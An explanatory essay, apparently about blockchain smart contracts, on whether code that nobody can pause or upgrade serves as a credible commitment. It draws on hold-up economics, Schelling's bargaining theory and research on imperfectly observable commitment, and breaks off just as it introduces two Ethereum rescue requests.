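# Unstoppable Code as a Credible Commitment, and the Cost of Losing the Power to Intervene

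## Smart contracts and the powers that can stop them

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by its own rules. Escrow is one of its simplest uses. In an ordinary escrow, a third party keeps the buyer's money until the goods arrive. CSIRO's *Escrow*, a page from Australia's national science agency, describes a version in which a program holds the money instead. After the seller ships the goods, somebody reports on the delivery to the program. The program pays the seller if the report meets the agreed conditions, and refunds the buyer if it does not or if no report arrives by the deadline.

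Suppose the buyer finds out, an hour before the payment is due, that the delivery report is false. If a bank held the money, the buyer could call the bank, and a court could order it to wait. If a smart contract holds the money, whether anyone can stop the payment depends on how the developer wrote the program and on things outside the developer's control, such as the people who run the underlying blockchain. Some smart contracts let whoever holds a particular key pause, change or cancel them. Irrevocable code, also called unstoppable or immutable code, is a smart contract that no key holder can pause, change or cancel. The buyer then has no key holder to call, and the seller need not worry that one will stop the payment as a favour to the buyer.

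### Why nobody can edit the code by default

Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe a blockchain as a ledger copied across many computers, usually with no central authority. These computers, called nodes, group transactions into blocks. Each block carries a cryptographic link to the one before it, so changes to old blocks can be detected. On Ethereum, a well-known blockchain for smart contracts, the nodes that add blocks are called validators. A validator deposits some of the chain's currency, proposes a block when a random draw selects it, and attests to blocks that others propose. Validators earn rewards for this work and face penalties for misbehaviour, according to *Proof of stake*, part of the manual for Hyperledger Besu, a program that runs an Ethereum node.

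An ordinary Ethereum account belongs to whoever has its private key, a secret number used to sign transactions. A smart contract also has an account with an address and a balance, but according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the project's documentation, it has no private key, so even the developer who deployed it cannot sign for it. Only the contract's code controls the account, and the code runs only when a transaction reaches it.

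The network's record of each account has four fields: a counter, a balance, a fingerprint of the account's stored data and a fingerprint of its code. A contract's first three fields can change with use, but its code stays as it was when deployed. This is because every node that runs the contract must arrive at the same result, as Yaga and colleagues explain, and the nodes must agree on the new state of the ledger. If one machine ran an edited copy, the others would reject its results. TRON's *Upgrading smart contracts* describes the same default for its blockchain, where the code at an address stays as it is, bugs included.

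The need for identical results also prevents the contract from consulting outside sources, such as a courier's website. *Introduction to smart contracts*, another Ethereum page, explains that the contract must rely on an oracle, a service that brings outside facts onto the chain. Whoever runs the escrow's oracle can therefore decide where the money goes without having any power over the code.

Money can leave a smart contract only in the ways its developer wrote into the code. *Safe Remote Purchases*, an example in the manual for the contract language Vyper, relies on deposits instead of an oracle. For an item worth 100, the seller deposits 200 and the buyer pays in 200, half of it the price and half a deposit, so the contract holds 400. When the buyer confirms receipt, 100 goes back to the buyer and 300 to the seller. Both have a reason to finish the deal because both have money locked in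 it. But if the buyer dies, loses the key or refuses out of spite, all 400 stays locked, because after the purchase only the buyer's confirmation can release it.

### Five powers to intervene

A developer who wants a power to intervene, meaning any ability to stop, change or reverse what a contract does after launch, normally has to write it into the code before launch. The usual method is a line that checks who is calling the contract. *Introduction to smart contracts* gives the example of a cupcake vending machine. Anyone can run its purchase function, but its refill function first compares the caller's address with the owner's and stops if they differ. The same check on a function that pauses the contract or changes its rules would give the owner a power to intervene.

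A pause is the mildest of these powers. OpenZeppelin, which publishes ready-made contract code, offers a module that lets an authorised account trigger an emergency stop. The stop leaves other contracts on the chain running and affects only the functions that the developer has marked for it. An escrow developer could mark the payout to sellers but not the refund to buyers, and every pause would then favour buyers.

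An upgrade goes further, since it replaces the rules while the contract keeps its address and its assets. Nobody can edit deployed code, so the program is split in two, as the Ethereum guide *Upgrading smart contracts* explains. Users deal with a proxy contract, which holds the money, the data and the address of a second contract that contains the rules. When a user calls the proxy, it runs the code at that address on its own data and balance. To upgrade, somebody with the right to do so deploys a third contract with new rules and changes the stored address. The same escrow may then pay a different person, even though no deployed code has changed. A seller who wants to know whether a contract is irrevocable must also find out whether it takes its rules from another contract, and who can change which contract it uses.

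The right to upgrade can belong to a single account, to a vote of token holders, or to a multisig, which is a contract that acts only when enough of its key holders sign, say four out of seven. The diamond pattern splits the rules across several contracts, so a key holder can be given the right to replace only some functions. A timelock forces a delay between the decision and the change, which gives users who dislike the new rules time to take their money out but also slows urgent repairs. A developer with no upgrade power can still deploy a better contract at a new address and ask everyone to move, though the old one keeps running for those who stay.

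The power to freeze an escrow's funds belongs to someone who may not know the escrow exists. Suppose the contract holds a stablecoin, a token that a company issues and aims to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The token is itself a smart contract, and its rules may let the issuer block an address. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite the terms of Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, which reserve the right to freeze USDC at addresses on its blocked list. An escrow with irrevocable code could therefore run exactly as written and order the payment, but fail to pay because the token contract rejects the transfer.

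Validators can halt every contract on a chain if they stop producing blocks, as those of BNB Chain did in October 2022 during a theft from a bridge (a service that carries assets between blockchains). Nothing inside the escrow changes, but no transaction can reach it, so nobody can report a delivery or get paid. The halt also pauses any deadline counted in blocks, the method CSIRO recommends because the clock times on blocks are imprecise. A deadline set in hours can pass while the seller is unable to report a delivery.

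The remaining power is the fork, a change to the blockchain's shared rules or history. Developers write new software, validators decide whether to run it, and users decide whether to follow. Older software still accepts new blocks after a soft fork but rejects them after a hard fork, which splits the chain in two if some people refuse to switch. In 2016 Ethereum's users agreed to a hard fork to return about $50 million that an attacker had taken from a contract called the DAO, and the old chain continued under the name Ethereum Classic. Because such changes are possible, Yaga and colleagues prefer to call blockchains "tamper evident and tamper resistant" rather than "immutable," which they regard as not strictly true. "Immutable" is even less accurate for a permissioned chain, where an owner or consortium decides who may publish blocks and can replace any number of blocks.

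Irrevocable code thus cannot be paused or upgraded. Its developer can avoid a freeze by choosing an asset with no issuer, such as ether, Ethereum's own currency, but cannot prevent a halt or a fork.

### How far a power reaches, and who has it

Elem and Talmon sort emergency powers by scope and by authority. Scope is how much an intervention touches, and it has five levels. ("Protocol" here means a whole application, which may consist of many contracts.)

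| Scope | What the intervention reaches | In the escrow example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Every application on the chain | Validators halt the chain, and this sale stops along with everything else |
| Asset | One token, whoever has it | The issuer suspends all transfers of the stablecoin |
| Protocol | One whole application | The company behind the escrow pauses every sale |
| Module | One function of an application | The company stops payouts to sellers and leaves refunds open |
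| Account | Particular addresses | The issuer freezes the seller's account |

Authority is about who can act. Key holders are a fixed set of one or more people whose signatures are enough to act. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, used this authority to freeze $182 million in January 2026. A delegated council is a committee with limited emergency powers and often a duty to report on their use. For example, in November 2025 the seven-member emergency group of the Ethereum application StakeWise destroyed tokens in a thief's wallet and reissued them to an address the community controlled. A governance vote requires a formal ballot or some other broad agreement. In May 2025, a vote on the Sui blockchain approved the recovery of funds stolen from an exchange called Cetus, with 90.9% of the stake in favor.

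Unlike key holders, a council has a mandate and answers to somebody. Both may use a multisig, so the number of signatures does not distinguish them. Elem and Talmon expect concentrated authority to act faster and broad authority to be more accountable.

Real cases do not always fit into one cell. On Sui, validators had already frozen the thief's addresses before anyone voted. Elem and Talmon's table lists issuers' blocklists under both asset and account. People also dispute who controls a freeze. The crypto exchange Bybit said the VeChain blockchain had a hidden ability to freeze funds. VeChain replied that its validators enforce a blocklist under a 2019 community vote, and that no administrator has a key to it. A listed address cannot move its money under either description, but the two differ on how many people would have to agree before another address is added.

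### Strong and weak smart contracts

Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, defines a smart contract as any agreement that executes automatically, and he includes ordinary vending machines. He classifies these contracts by how hard they are to revoke or change. A court can alter a weak smart contract fairly easily once it is under way, but altering a strong one is so difficult that it would make no sense for a court to try. In one of his examples, payment for mowing a lawn depends on a sensor that measures the grass. The payment is automatic but the mowing is not, and a court can excuse the person who was supposed to do it. Raskin imagines making the contract stronger with a device in that person's brain that causes crippling pain until the lawn is mown.

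The difficulty of intervening seems a better test for blockchain programs than whether they are immutable. An escrow behind a proxy is a weak commitment if one company within a court's reach holds the upgrade key, since the court can order the company to use it. Without that key, the remaining remedy is to persuade the developers, validators and users of an entire blockchain to intervene over one sale. This is possible but prohibitively difficult, which makes the contract a strong commitment. A large enough loss can make intervention worth the effort, as it did with the DAO.

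Raskin also writes that courts will be "helpless ex post" against strong contracts, but this probably goes too far. A court that cannot stop a payment can still order the seller to return the money, if it can find the seller.

He compares the parties to such a contract with Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Ulysses made a commitment, which is a promise or threat that restricts its maker's later choices. A commitment is credible when others believe it because its maker cannot go back on it or would not want to. The counterparty, the other side of a deal, must decide whether to rely on the promise. When an AI agent makes the deal, its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

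A buyer who cannot stop the escrow program makes a more believable promise to pay the seller than a buyer who can. But that buyer also has to pay when the delivery report is false. When is it better that nobody can stop the program?

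## Why giving up a choice can make a promise believable

a16z's *Computers that make commitments* (2020) is a plain statement of the case for programs that nobody can stop. Its author, Chris Dixon, works for a venture capital firm that invests in digital assets, so he has a stake in the answer. People control ordinary computers, he writes, either directly or through organisations, whereas on a well-designed blockchain the code is in charge. His best-known example is Bitcoin's promise that there will never be more than 21 million bitcoins. A company could have made the same promise, but he doubts that many people would have trusted it, because companies change their minds. He also expects outside developers to invest more safely in a service whose rules nobody can change.

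Dixon's evidence is that by January 2020 users had locked up hundreds of millions of dollars in two Ethereum applications: Compound, a lending service, and Maker DAO, which issues a currency meant to keep a stable price. This is weak evidence that the users believed in the code. People also keep money in banks that can change their terms, and some of these users may simply have come for the interest. The argument itself is more interesting, and it needs five premises:

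1. The promisor will later want to break the promise.
2. The counterparty foresees this and holds back.
3. Removing the choice removes the temptation.
4. The removal is real, and the counterparty can check it.
5. The parties gain more from the commitment than they lose when the code is wrong.

Premises 1 to 3 apply to any commitment device, meaning any arrangement that removes or penalises a later choice so that others believe a promise or threat. Economists therefore worked on these premises long before blockchains existed. Premise 4 depends on how developers deploy their code, and premise 5 depends on how often the code goes wrong and what the mistakes cost.

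### The temptation to pay less

Suppose a dataset is worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anybody else. A supplier can make it for 40, and the two agree on a price of 60. The supplier would gain 20 and the buyer 40. The buyer puts the 60 into a smart contract that pays on delivery, but keeps a key that can pause the payment. Once the supplier has made the dataset, the buyer pauses the payment and offers 20 instead. The supplier has already spent the 40 and has no other customer, so it accepts and loses 20 on the deal.

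Economists call it hold-up when one party forces worse terms on a partner who has already made an investment that is of no use elsewhere. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day in fixed costs and $1,500 a day to run. A publisher rents it for $5,500 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The next-best customer would pay $3,500. Even if there was plenty of competition before the owner installed the press, there is little afterwards, so the publisher can cut the rent to almost $3,500 and still have the use of it. With no second customer, the rent could fall to $2,500, which is the running cost plus the $1,000 a day the press would be worth elsewhere.

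The press owner can do the same thing to the publisher. A newspaper without a press misses its next edition, so the owner can invent breakdowns or maintenance costs and demand a higher rent. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) describes how the actor James Gandolfini threatened to stop filming *The Sopranos* in the middle of production unless HBO raised his pay from $400,000 to $800,000 an episode. HBO would have lost more by stopping, so it agreed.

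Even a well-meaning promisor can want to break a promise. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagine a government that wants only what is best for society. It would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will never build dams there. But if people build houses anyway, the best choice is then to build dams to protect the houses. People know this, so they build. Patents raise the same problem. A government wants inventors to expect a monopoly, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody use it.

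This problem is known as time inconsistency: the best plan at the start is no longer the best plan when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the policymaker makes the best available decision in each period, taking past decisions as given and expecting to choose in the same way later. That sounds like good government, but it can do worse than a plan that nobody can revise. They demonstrate this with two periods. Let S be the social objective, x₁ and x₂ the public's earlier and later decisions, and π₂ the government's later decision. The functions X₁ and X₂ give the public's decisions in response to policy. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that

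∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could fix π₂ at the start would choose it so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later decision on what people do beforehand, such as whether they build on the flood plain, multiplied by how much those actions matter to society. By the second period the houses are either there or not, so the government has no reason to count this effect. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government takes the whole future into account, so the problem is not short-sightedness. The government cannot make itself count the effect once people have already acted.

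The extra term disappears, and premise 1 is harmless, if nobody's earlier decision depends on the later one. A commitment device is therefore useful only when somebody has to act before the promise falls due. If the supplier had made the dataset years ago for some other reason, a low offer would still be unpleasant, but it could no longer discourage the investment.

### What the counterparty does about it

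If the supplier is sure that the buyer will pause the payment, it expects to lose 20 and refuses the job. The dataset is worth 100 and costs 40 to produce, so 60 of value is lost. The buyer would have gained 40 of that, and misses out because it has the power to pay less.

Usually the supplier is unsure whether the buyer will pay in full. Let q be the probability of abuse. The supplier gains 20 if the buyer pays in full and loses 20 otherwise, so the average gain is 20(1 − q) − 20q, or 20 − 40q. A supplier who cares only about the average accepts the job up to q = 0.5. The supplier can also ask for a higher price to cover the risk. The buyer would pay at most 100, and at that price the average gain is 60(1 − q) − 20q, or 60 − 80q, so the same supplier would accept up to q = 0.75.

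| Probability of abuse | Supplier's average gain at a price of 60 | Buyer's average gain at a price of 60 | Lowest price the supplier would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 50 | about 47 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.6 | No deal | No deal | 70 |
| 0.75 | No deal | No deal | 100 |
| 0.9 | No deal | No deal | 220, more than the dataset is worth |

In each of the first three rows, the two gains add up to 60. Abuse moves money from the supplier to the buyer, which may be unfair, but the dataset still gets made and society is no poorer. Society loses when a deal never happens, and each lost deal costs it 60. The thresholds depend on how little the buyer offers. If the buyer offers almost nothing instead of 20, the deal happens only up to q = 1/3 at a price of 60, and up to q = 0.6 at a price of 100.

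Honest buyers have the most reason to dislike this arrangement. If a share q of buyers would abuse the pause and the supplier cannot tell which ones, honest buyers pay the higher price while dishonest ones still pay 20. At q = 0.75, an honest buyer would have to pay the full 100 and gain nothing. Some honest buyers would probably leave before that point, raising the share of dishonest buyers among those who remain. An honest buyer would therefore like to prove that the pause is gone, and might do better by giving it up than by promising not to use it.

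Instead of refusing to deal, a company may trade but hold back on investment. Holden and Malani illustrate this with invented figures for Apple and Corning, which makes the glass for Apple's phones. Each company can spend 5 on an improvement. Apple's would raise the value of the glass to Apple from 32 to 40, and Corning's would cut the cost of making it from 16 to 10. Both improvements are worth making. But if the companies renegotiate the price afterwards and split the gains equally, Apple gets only 4 of the 8 it created, and Corning gets only 3 of its 6, so neither invests. They still trade, but their total gain is 16, when it could have been 20 after paying for both improvements. This loss is harder to notice than a refusal because the companies still seem to be doing business as usual.

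Klein and colleagues also expect a publisher who fears hold-up to pay for standby facilities or larger stocks, and both sides to avoid investments that would lock them in. The dataset example leaves out this protective spending, so it understates the loss when it treats abuse below the threshold as a mere transfer. Newspaper publishers generally own their presses, unlike book publishers. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be partly because a newspaper cannot wait for a press, while a book can be sent to a printer in another city. That explanation fits premise 2.

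People do not always hold back. In the best-known American case, the Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents per salmon. It took them to Alaska, where they refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents. Holden and Malani list half a dozen other court cases, about oats, breweries, lawn mowers and radar sets, and in each one somebody had already gone ahead with the deal. These people either did not see the hold-up coming or thought the risk was worth taking, as a supplier facing q = 0.25 would. Premise 2 therefore seems right as a tendency, and the size of the loss depends on how suspicious people are.

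### How a weaker hand can do better

Foresight also produces bad results when nobody is trying to cheat anyone. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected, so once people have formed their expectations, a policymaker can gain by allowing a little more inflation. But people expect this too, and the economy ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment than it would have with stable prices. A policymaker who had to keep prices stable would do better than one free to choose the best policy each year.

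The economist Thomas Schelling had described the value of such restrictions two decades earlier. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argues that "weakness is often strength," because someone who cannot give way forces the other side to do so, even if that side is richer, stronger or cleverer and so seems to have more bargaining power. The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school and that he saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

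His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer can claim that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price paid for the house is more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. The bet has made the buyer's claim true, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Any penalty of more than $4,000 would have been enough, since that is the most the buyer could gain by agreeing to a higher price.

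In this example, the buyer gains $4,000 at the seller's expense, and Schelling's essay mostly leaves aside bargaining that makes both sides better off. The case for irrevocable code needs a commitment that both sides want, which Schelling discusses under the heading of promises. He notes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. In another of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release a prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to talk. Both would be better off if the prisoner could make a binding promise, but they may not find a way to do it.

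The dataset buyer is in the same position as the prisoner. If the buyer can pause the contract, a suspicious supplier won't believe the promise to pay, and the buyer gets nothing. If the buyer can't pause it, the supplier does the work, the contract pays 60, and the buyer gains 40. The buyer is better off without the power to pause, even though this leaves fewer options after delivery.

Someone making a promise can remove the temptation to break it either by giving up the choice, as in a contract with no pause, or by making the choice too expensive, as in the bet. In the dataset example, abusing the pause saves the buyer 40, so a penalty of more than 40 that was sure to apply would be enough.

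Either method can fail if somebody can undo it. Schelling points out that the house seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party might well agree, because there will be no $5,000 to collect if the sale falls through. Schelling calls the forfeit a "transfer cost" because it only moves money from one person to another, and people can usually negotiate over such a transfer. To prevent this, the buyer could bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. Schelling also imagines a firm that specialises in such arrangements and depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

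Premise 3 can also fail because the promisor may have some other means of pressure. Irrevocable code removes the temptation only if it takes away every choice that the promisor could use as a threat. The escrow with double deposits described earlier has no key holder, but it still allows hold-up. If the buyer refuses to confirm receipt, the buyer loses 100 and the seller loses 300, so the buyer could receive the goods and then demand a private payment of 50 before confirming. Making this code irrevocable doesn't remove that threat, and it prevents a rescue by anyone else. A contract that pays the dataset supplier as soon as the file arrives is better in this respect, since the buyer has nothing left to withhold.

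### A penalty that nobody can call off

Holden and Malani explain why courts have trouble stopping hold-up. When two companies sign a contract and later agree on a higher price, the change may be hold-up, or it may be a sensible response to a rise in costs that would otherwise have ended the deal. A court should enforce the new price only in the second case, but often it cannot tell the two apart. Courts used to reject nearly all such changes, including the sensible ones. Most now allow a change unless somebody obtained it by improper threats or in bad faith, which again requires a judgement about the facts. A promise never to renegotiate does not help, because American courts do not enforce it.

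The companies could agree on a penalty for anyone who reopens the deal. But courts dislike penalties larger than the actual loss, and the parties may agree to drop the penalty when it comes due. Paying it to the victim can encourage the victim to invest too much, and if it goes to a stranger, both parties would rather split the money between themselves. Holden and Malani suggest, half seriously, a machine filled with the promisor's cash that burns the money if the promisor breaks the deal or if anyone, including a court, tries to switch the machine off. They observe that a smart contract comes close to such a machine.

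In their version, a program takes the penalty from the offender's account and sends it to random addresses on the blockchain. It also publishes the private keys to those addresses, so anyone can take the money. They compare this to announcing that a pile of cash is on a street corner in Manhattan. There is no third party to negotiate with, which addresses Schelling's worry about the bet. If a court later ordered the victim to compensate the offender, the program could increase the penalty by the same amount.

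The penalty could simply lock in the original contract, so that nobody can renegotiate for any reason. More ambitiously, it could enforce rules for renegotiation that keep both sides investing. Holden and Malani take these rules from a 1994 paper by Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey. In the Apple example, Apple may make one final offer, and Corning may either accept it or insist on a default deal. Under the default, Apple pays 23⅓ and Corning delivers the glass with a probability of 5/6 (for a large order, this could mean five sixths of the quantity). If Corning has spent 5 to cut its cost to 10, the default leaves it with 23⅓ − (5/6 × 10) − 5 = 10. If it has not, the default leaves it with 23⅓ − (5/6 × 16) = 10. Corning therefore loses nothing by investing, and a slightly different default would make it prefer to invest. Apple's best offer gives Corning the same 10, and Apple keeps the rest, so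 it receives the full 8 from its own investment of 5. Both companies invest, and the total gain rises from 16 to 20.

These rules work only if Apple really cannot make a second offer after Corning refuses the first, and really has to honour the default. The program would have to detect any second offer, even one made over lunch, and any side deal in which Apple pays the agreed price for this order but gets an artificially low price on the next. Holden and Malani propose giving the program access to both companies' messages and bank accounts, but concede that it could not monitor conversations in person. The companies must also be able to cover the penalty. An honest mistake can be costly, because a draft offer that Apple emailed by accident would count as final.

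The rules also require the companies to agree on what the glass costs and what it is worth. In theory, even a slight disagreement may cause the arrangement to fail. More complicated schemes, designed to get the parties to reveal these figures truthfully, do even worse. Holden and Malani cite a 2017 experiment in which such schemes performed worse the more the participants' information differed, though small differences did only limited damage.

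The simple lock seems the more useful part of the proposal. Courts struggle because they cannot verify the facts, and a program can't verify them any better. A program that only locks in the deal avoids this problem by allowing no excuses, even true ones. Holden and Malani accept this and recommend the lock only where hold-up is likely to cost more than inflexibility, which restates premise 5. Their argument is theoretical, and their working paper has not been peer reviewed and reports no trial with real contracts. They disclose that both had consulted for a startup that builds blockchain applications and that Malani advised a blockchain company, though they say neither connection bears on the question.

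### When reputation, courts and deposits are enough

People made believable promises long before smart contracts, so irrevocable code is useful only where it does better than the older methods. The most common of these is probably the hope of future business. Suppose the dataset buyer and supplier may deal again, but the supplier would never return after a hold-up. An honest buyer gains 40 on each deal, while a buyer who holds up the supplier and pays 20 for a dataset worth 100 gains 80 once. If each deal has a probability r of leading to another, honesty brings an average total of 40/(1 − r). This is more than 80 when r is above 0.5, which gives the buyer enough reason to be honest with or without a pause.

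If the supplier charges more to cover the risk, abuse becomes more tempting. At a price of 70, an honest buyer gains only 30 each time, while a dishonest one still gains 80, so by the same calculation r must now exceed 0.625.

Reputation fails when both sides know which deal is the last. The buyer has no reason to be honest in that deal, so the supplier refuses it. That makes the deal before it the last one, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier deal. In practice, people seldom reason that far, but they do behave differently when they are about to leave. The buyer's reputation among other suppliers could keep the buyer honest instead, but those suppliers, like a court, may have no way to check the buyer's claim that the data was poor.

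The threat of a lawsuit works if suing is worthwhile. The supplier has a claim to 60 and an offer of 20. If it is certain to win, suing is worthwhile as long as the legal costs stay below 40. If the chance of winning is 70%, the claim is worth 42 on average, and the costs must stay below 22. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even a good claim may not be worth bringing if it is small. The facts can also be hard to establish. In the Alaska case the trial court sided with the fishermen and the appeal court with the company, and a legal scholar who went back to the records a century later found evidence on both sides. Klein and colleagues add that even a perfectly enforceable contract can leave room for hold-up, because the victim may be unable to wait while the case goes through the courts.

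Irrevocable code changes who has to sue when a buyer and a supplier disagree. If the buyer can pause the payment, an unpaid supplier must sue to get the money, but if nobody can pause it, the supplier already has the money and a buyer with a real complaint must sue to get it back. This protects the supplier's investment but shifts the expense and delay of suing to the honest buyer.

If an agent holds a deposit, somebody must decide when the buyer has broken the deal, and that person may make a mistake or favour one side. The deposit must also exceed 40 if the buyer is certain to lose it after a hold-up, or 80 if there is only an even chance of losing it. The supplier's actual loss is 40, so a court could regard the larger deposit as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Many buyers, especially small ones, cannot afford to leave that much money idle.

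Schelling suggests splitting a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side ever risks much. This suits work that is useful in parts, but not a dataset that is worth 100 only when complete. A buyer who has paid for three quarters of it depends on the supplier for the rest, and the supplier could then demand more. The buyer could instead hire the supplier as an employee or buy the supplier's company, which is the solution that interests Klein and colleagues most. But a supplier with many customers cannot merge with all of them, and a buyer who needs only one dataset does not need to bring the supplier in-house.

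Irrevocable code is therefore most useful to strangers who will deal only once, over a sum too small to sue for, on terms a program can check. Two large companies with a long relationship need it less, and they more often have good reasons to revise their contract. The developers in the a16z essay are somewhere in between. If a company changes its rules at one developer's expense, the others can see it, so concern for its reputation protects developers as long as it wants to attract new ones. Once it has enough developers and its users would find it hard to leave, it may decide it can accept a worse reputation.

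## How irrevocable deployed code is in practice

The fourth premise is that the promisor has really given up the choice, and that the counterparty can check this. Suppose the dataset buyer deploys a contract with no pause function, and the supplier reads the code before starting work. Does it matter if there is a small chance that the supplier missed something?

Models of commitment usually assume that the second player sees the first player's move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) dropped this assumption and found that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of committing first.

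### When the inspection can be wrong

The dataset example shows why. The buyer either removes the pause or keeps it, and the supplier's inspection is right 99% of the time. If the supplier is certain that the buyer has removed the pause, it treats an inspection that finds one as mistaken and does the work anyway. But a buyer who knows this does better to keep the pause, since holding up the supplier brings 80 instead of 40. The supplier therefore cannot be certain that the pause is gone. If the supplier is instead certain that the buyer has kept the pause, it treats a clean inspection as mistaken and refuses the job, so the buyer gains nothing by removing the pause. There is then no deal, just as if the supplier could not read the code.

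This last outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own plan. It is the only one in which neither side leaves anything to chance. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, by Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997), objects that Bagwell's claim holds only if we ignore plans that involve chance. In the dataset example, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer removes the pause 99% of the time. The supplier always works after a clean inspection and works about 49% of the time after a bad one. A bad inspection is as likely to be wrong as right, so the supplier then neither gains nor loses on average by working. The buyer's average gain is 39.8, compared with 40 if inspections were perfect. If inspections were wrong 10% of the time, it would still be about 37.6.

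In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the two predictions on 120 economics students in Berlin. The students played a game much like Bagwell's for five rounds, with a new partner each time. A first mover who committed earned 4.80 German marks if the second mover gave way, compared with 3.20 in the outcome that Bagwell's result predicts. Second movers saw only a signal of the first mover's choice. The signal was always right in one group, wrong 1% of the time in another, and wrong 10% of the time in the third. Each group had 20 first movers, and the table gives the number who committed.

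| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

In Huck and Müller's experiment, when signals had a 1% error, nearly everyone had learned to commit by the last round, which contradicts Bagwell's prediction. With a 10% error, only 7 of the 20 committed in the first round. That round may be the better guide to irrevocable code, which is most useful to strangers who deal only once and so have no chance to learn. The comparison isn't exact, because the second mover in this game loses from the commitment, whereas the dataset supplier gains from it.

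Bagwell's argument also requires mistakes in both directions, so that a clean contract sometimes looks bad and a bad one sometimes looks clean. Mistakes in reading code mostly go in one direction. A supplier can easily miss a hidden pause, but if it thinks it has found one, it can point to the line and the buyer can clear up a false alarm. The supplier then has good reason to refuse when it finds a pause, so a buyer who keeps one gains 80 if the supplier misses it and nothing otherwise. The buyer does better by removing the pause as long as the supplier would find a hidden one more than half the time.

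The cost of checking the code may be a bigger problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first move leaves both sides no better off than if nobody could observe it. A supplier who is sure that the pause is gone will not pay to check, and a buyer who knows that nobody checks will keep the pause. Commitment regains its value if the model allows for occasional mistakes, which real people make. But a supplier who expects to gain 20 would still lose money by spending 30 on an audit. Small deals between strangers therefore need a standard contract that many people use, so that one audit can serve them all.

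### What the supplier has to check

*Smart Contracts* (Mik, 2022) argues that most users benefit very little from the fact that anyone can read a contract's code on a public blockchain. Mik, a law professor, points out that developers often publish only the low-level code that the network runs, and that even the readable form makes sense only to people who know the programming language. She imagines a contract described as making twelve monthly payments from one account to another, but whose code also sends 0.1% of each payment to an anonymous third account. A user who relied on the description would probably not notice.

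The supplier most urgently needs to check for upgrade keys, because a buyer who has one can restore the pause function after delivery. The code may show which address controls upgrades, but not who holds the key to that address. The holder could be an independent auditor, or the buyer under another name. A buyer who wants to be believed should therefore remove the upgrade function rather than give the key to someone the supplier has never met.

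The supplier must also read every other contract that this one calls. As Mik notes, even perfect code can produce unexpected results when it interacts with flawed or malicious code, and a test network cannot reproduce all the contracts it will interact with on the real one. Other people's powers over the payment do not appear in the buyer's code. The supplier has to read the token's code and the issuer's terms to learn whether the issuer can block the payment, and has to know how the chain works and what its validators have done before to learn whether they can block it.

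Outside data is the hardest part to check. If the buyer controls the oracle that reports the dataset's arrival, the buyer can stop the payment without a pause by sending no report. An independent oracle is better, but Mik observes that anyone with enough money at stake may try to bribe it. Some oracle networks therefore make their members deposit money, which they lose if they report falsely. Mik objects that this works only if the deposits are worth more than the assets that depend on the report. If the members stand to lose $1 million and their report controls $5 million, a bribe of $2 million leaves both the members and the briber better off. Many such networks also rely on agreement among several sources, which works for a share price but not for a delivery that only the two parties saw.

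Mik concludes that smart contracts cannot eliminate the need for trust. That seems right, but the supplier needs much less than a contract that requires no trust. Suppose each of the five checks (keys, other contracts, issuer, validators and outside data) leaves a 5% chance of failure. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 23%. If a failure costs as much as the hold-up in the earlier example, the supplier's average gain at a price of 60 falls from 20 to about 11, which is still enough for the supplier to take the job.

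### Two requests to rescue ether

These figures are invented, and nobody can tell from a contract's code how likely a fork is. The best evidence is how people have responded to requests to override a contract. Ethereum's users have faced two famous requests, and they agreed to one and refused the other.

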